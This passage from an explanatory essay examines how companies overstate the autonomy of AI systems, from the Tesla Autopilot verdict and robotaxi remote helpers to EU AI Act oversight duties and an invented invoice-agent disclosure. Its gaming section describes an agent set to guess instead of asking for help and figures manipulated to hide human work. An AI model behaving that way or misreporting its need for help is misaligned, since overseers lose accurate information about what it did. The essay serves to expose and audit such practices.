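The $243 million Florida verdict against Tesla was based on product-liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products or inadequate warnings. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it.

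In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

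Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida. The appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the states want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would cut the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

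Business groups argue in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that the verdict punishes Tesla for a driver's recklessness. The plaintiffs had said that the car should have had three more features:

- limits on where drivers could use Autopilot
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

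The brief replies that these weren't standard in 2019, that extra braking could cause rear-end collisions, and that drivers already knew they had to watch the road. It warns that manufacturers will drop useful safety features if adding one exposes them to claims that they should have added more.

The argument about industry standards is only partly convincing. By 2018, GM's Super Cruise tracked the driver's eyes with a camera and worked only on mapped highways, so two of the three features were on sale, though not widely. The brief's point about McGee's driving is stronger. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, so better software might not have stopped the car.

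It remains unclear whether McGee would have reached for the phone in a car without Autopilot. Electrek says that McGee trusted Autopilot to prevent a crash and blames Tesla's marketing for that trust. If this is right, limiting where Autopilot worked could have prevented the crash, because McGee would have had no system to rely on. The verdict shows that a jury can hold a company partly responsible even if the driver was plainly careless, but the jury did not find that the name "Autopilot" by itself caused the crash.

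### Rules on what systems do

Other rules apply regardless of what a company calls its product. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or a Level 2 system was in use. They must report many minor collisions involving robotaxis, but only serious crashes involving Level 2 cars, such as those that kill someone or set off an airbag.

NHTSA can fine companies that leave important facts out of required crash reports. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million because its first reports on the 2023 San Francisco crash didn't mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian. NHTSA can therefore use its reporting order to correct a false account of a crash, but the reports can't show how often people help the cars, because a takeover that ends safely isn't a crash.

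No federal rule required the seven companies in Senator Markey's investigation to disclose how often people help their vehicles, and all of them declined to do so. Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate, but acknowledged that remote helpers "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. According to his office's announcement, *Markey Investigation into Autonomous Vehicle Companies’ Use of Remote Assistance Operators* (Markey, 2026), he would soon introduce a bill that would set standards for where helpers work, their qualifications and the delay on their connections, and require companies to report on remote assistance. The reporting requirement would be the most useful for checking claims of autonomy, provided the reports included how often helpers step in and how often they change what the car does.

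In July 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin of California proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews, driving through crime scenes and clogging intersections. Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, links the proposal to a series of incidents in which Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco and needed towing. The proposal judges a service by the trouble it causes rather than by its staffing. It would give companies a reason to fix the problem by whatever means worked best, but the public wouldn't learn from it whether better software or more human helpers had fixed it.

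The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their outputs and stop them. Organizations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. In July 2026, EU lawmakers postponed the start of these duties to December 2, 2027 for a list of high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act doesn't require companies to publish how often people intervene. Cars come under separate EU approval rules.

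### Supervised for the regulator, autonomous for the buyer

A company can tell a regulator that a system is supervised and sell the same system as autonomous. In a 2020 letter, Tesla told the California DMV that FSD, which customers were paying for under the name Full Self-Driving, was a Level 2 system. California's testing rules for autonomous vehicles begin at Level 3, so Tesla didn't need a permit to let customers use FSD and didn't have to report how often they took over.

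California's 2022 law narrows this gap because its naming ban applies to exactly the systems that a company classifies as Level 2, but the gap remains. In December 2025, Electrek objected that Tesla was advertising a "Robotaxi" service in California with cars that it considered capable only of Level 2 driving. Because the manufacturer determines the level, it also has a large say in which rules apply to it.

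Software vendors can similarly benefit under the EU's AI Act from describing a product one way in technical documents and another way in advertising. A system on the Act's high-risk list can be exempt from most of the duties if it only prepares material for a person's decision and doesn't profile people. For example, a vendor of an agent that handles housing benefit applications could state in its technical file that the agent sorts documents for a caseworker, but advertise in its brochure that the agent "decides claims from start to finish". The Act provides some protection against this because it defines a system's intended purpose partly by the developer's sales material, so a regulator could use the brochure as evidence.

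A supervisor who exists but has no time to supervise is a harder case. If the caseworker has to confirm 300 of the agent's decisions an hour, each one gets 12 seconds. The vendor could truthfully tell a regulator that a person approves every decision and tell customers that the agent makes nearly all the decisions itself. The time spent on each approval and the share of decisions the caseworker changes would show which description is more accurate.

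Anyone can start checking a claim, without engineering knowledge, by comparing what a company tells buyers with what it tells regulators and courts. This comparison was an early step in the Tesla case. According to Electrek, the DMV found that Tesla was describing its system differently to the public and to the department.

### What outside checks can detect

California has the longest record of making companies count human interventions. Companies testing autonomous cars there had to file yearly reports of *disengagements*, cases where the software failed and gave up control or the test driver took over for safety. A company's reports could show whether its cars were improving on similar roads, but they were a poor way to compare companies.

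For 2019, Baidu, a Chinese technology company, reported one disengagement every 18,050 miles, better than Waymo's one every 13,219. For 2018, Baidu had reported one every 206 miles. But its 2019 figure came from only six disengagements in 108,300 miles. With so few events, chance could have produced that result if the true rate were anywhere from about one every 8,300 miles to one every 49,000, a range that includes Waymo's rate.

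Even with more miles, the comparison would still have had problems, because each company decided where to test and which takeovers had been necessary for safety. A company could improve its score by moving to easier roads or by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, and waiting longer could make testing more dangerous. Commercial driverless rides didn't count, because the rule covered only testing. In 2025 the DMV proposed replacing the reports with data on more specific events, including system failures and cars that get stuck.

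*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes assessing a software agent's autonomy by reading the code that runs it instead of watching it work. This orchestration code connects the model to its tools and determines when it has to stop. Reviewers score the code for *impact*, or what the agent can change, and for *oversight*, or how people can monitor and control it. The researchers tried the method on applications built with AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for agents.

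One of AutoGen's settings determines whether the program asks for a person's input at every turn, never, or only when the conversation is about to end. A reviewer who finds "never" beside a tool that sends payments can tell that the agent can spend money without approval, without running it and risking a payment.

The same reviewer could miss hidden labour. If the code sends each order to an outside service called "process order" and waits for a reply, it would look the same whether the service is software or a room full of typists. The code also doesn't show whether the person who approves payments reads them. Code inspection is therefore better at detecting missing safeguards than concealed workers.

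Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*. A developer would submit evidence of its agent's behavior to an independent body, which would certify the highest level of autonomy at which the agent may operate in a particular environment. Some of the evidence could come from the assisted evaluation described earlier, in which a helper becomes more involved until the agent succeeds. The developer would need a new assessment after a significant change to the agent, such as a new model or new tools.

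A certificate would help a company that wants to know whether somebody else's agent might act without permission. It would do less to expose autonowashing, because it sets only a maximum level of autonomy, and an agent certified for Level 5 could still depend on people for half of its work. A certificate would also need to state who else was working during the test, because Feng and colleagues' levels measure only the user's involvement.

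Public indexes, such as the AI Agent Index, collect what developers publish about their products. Readers can use them to find that a company has documented nothing about human approval, or that its manual contradicts its website. But if a company's documents are false and consistent with each other, an index will repeat the false claims. Presto's statements to investors would have appeared accurate in an index until the SEC examined how orders reached the kitchen.

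The most direct check is to examine the logs of who did what, but the company usually holds them. The Benavides case shows the risk of relying on a company to produce them. Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data didn't exist, but an outside researcher retrieved it. Electrek reported that the trial judge sanctioned the company for "willful" violations. An auditor needs access to the original records and a way to tell whether any are missing.

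### A disclosure for an invoice agent

An invented example shows what a company could publish. A vendor sells an "autonomous accounts clerk" that reads suppliers' invoices, matches them with purchase orders and pays them. The EU's high-risk list wouldn't normally include such an agent, so the oversight duty wouldn't apply. One customer receives 10,000 invoices in June, and the vendor reports the following.

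| Item | June | How the vendor counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks started | 8,000 | One task is one invoice, from arrival to payment. Limits kept the other 2,000 from the agent |
| Finished without help | 6,000 (75%) | Nobody at the customer, the vendor or a contractor acted on the task before payment |
| Finished with help | 1,600 (20%) | A person approved, corrected or supplied something |
| Handed over | 400 (5%) | A person completed the task |
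| Interventions per 100 tasks | 30 | 10 by the customer's staff and 20 by the vendor's contractors |
| Human minutes per task | 1.5 | All human time, including monitoring and later checks |
| Errors in tasks finished without help | 2% | 6 errors in a random sample of 300 |
| Irreversible actions | 7,600 payments | 6,000 had no human involvement; 11 were wrong, and the customer recovered 8 |
| Operating limits | Up to $5,000 | Known suppliers, US dollars and a matching purchase order; the agent can't change bank details |
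| If nobody answers | The invoice waits | The agent doesn't pay after a time limit |

The vendor could advertise that its agent finishes 75 percent of tasks by itself. That is true of the tasks the agent started, but only 60 percent of the customer's invoices went through without help. If the vendor left out its contractors, as Presto did, it would report 10 interventions per 100 tasks instead of 30.

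Human minutes are the most useful figure for a buyer. People spent 12,000 minutes on the agent's tasks in June:

- 2,000 short interventions of 2 minutes each took 4,000 minutes.
- 400 handed-over invoices at 10 minutes each took another 4,000.
- Checking the sample of 300 took 4 minutes per invoice, or 1,200 minutes.
- Monitoring the queue took 2,800 minutes.

If the customer's staff used to spend 10 minutes on every invoice, the 8,000 tasks would have taken 80,000 minutes, so the agent saved 85 percent of that time. But staff still process the other 2,000 invoices by hand, so total human time fell from 100,000 minutes to 32,000, a saving of 68 percent. On these figures the product is well worth having, though it needs far more human help than "autonomous accounts clerk" suggests.

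Six errors in a sample of 300 give only a rough estimate. They are consistent with a true error rate of about 1 to 4 percent, or roughly 55 to 260 faulty tasks among the 6,000 that no person worked on. A buyer who needs a tighter estimate can ask for a larger sample. Some of these errors may be small, such as an expense in the wrong category, so the disclosure reports wrong payments separately.

An auditor could compare the 200 hours of human work the vendor reports for the month with the customer's timesheets and the contractors' bills. If those add up to 900 hours, people are doing work that the logs leave out. The auditor could also run the agent on copies of old invoices with the contractors locked out. If the agent finished far fewer than 75 percent correctly, the vendor would have to explain why.

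### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies object, as Waymo did to Markey, that such figures would help their competitors. This concern is fair for detailed records, because a list of the intersections a company's cars handle poorly, or the invoices its agent fails to process, would be valuable to a competitor and perhaps to a fraudster.

The objection that disclosure helps competitors is much weaker when companies publish only a few totals. Knowing that an invoice agent needs 30 interventions per 100 tasks doesn't show a rival how to build one that needs 20. Waymo published disengagement rates for its test cars in California for years and still became the leading US robotaxi company. If a current figure is sensitive, a company could give it to regulators immediately and publish it six months later. Buyers of business software can ask for the figures in their contracts without waiting for a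 law, and agree to keep them confidential.

Gaming is the more serious problem. Our invented vendor could improve its numbers without improving its agent in several ways:

- *Take fewer hard tasks.* It lowers the payment limit from $5,000 to $1,000. The agent now starts 5,000 tasks and finishes 4,500 without help, so its success rate rises from 75 to 90 percent. Yet it handles only 45 percent of all invoices by itself, down from 60.
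- *Split the tasks.* It counts reading an invoice and paying it as separate tasks. The 8,000 tasks become 16,000, and interventions fall from 30 to 15 per 100.
- *Stop asking.* The agent guesses when it is unsure, so interventions fall and errors rise.
- *Leave the work for later.* Staff correct mistakes after payment instead of before, and the vendor doesn't count that as help.

The disclosure makes each of these easier to notice because a reader can compare the tasks started with all the invoices received, and the interventions with the errors. Human minutes per invoice are harder to manipulate than the other figures, since splitting a task or delaying a correction doesn't reduce the time people spend. The auditor has to choose the sample, because the vendor could otherwise send the easiest invoices.

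May Mobility objected to publishing its rate because companies count help differently, and that problem would still apply to comparisons between vendors. Their customers' invoices may also differ in how messy and varied they are. The disclosure is more reliable for tracking one product at one customer, with the same definitions and similar invoices each month. If human minutes per invoice fell from 3.2 in June to 1.6 a year later while the error rate stayed at 2 percent, the customer would have good evidence that the agent needed less help.
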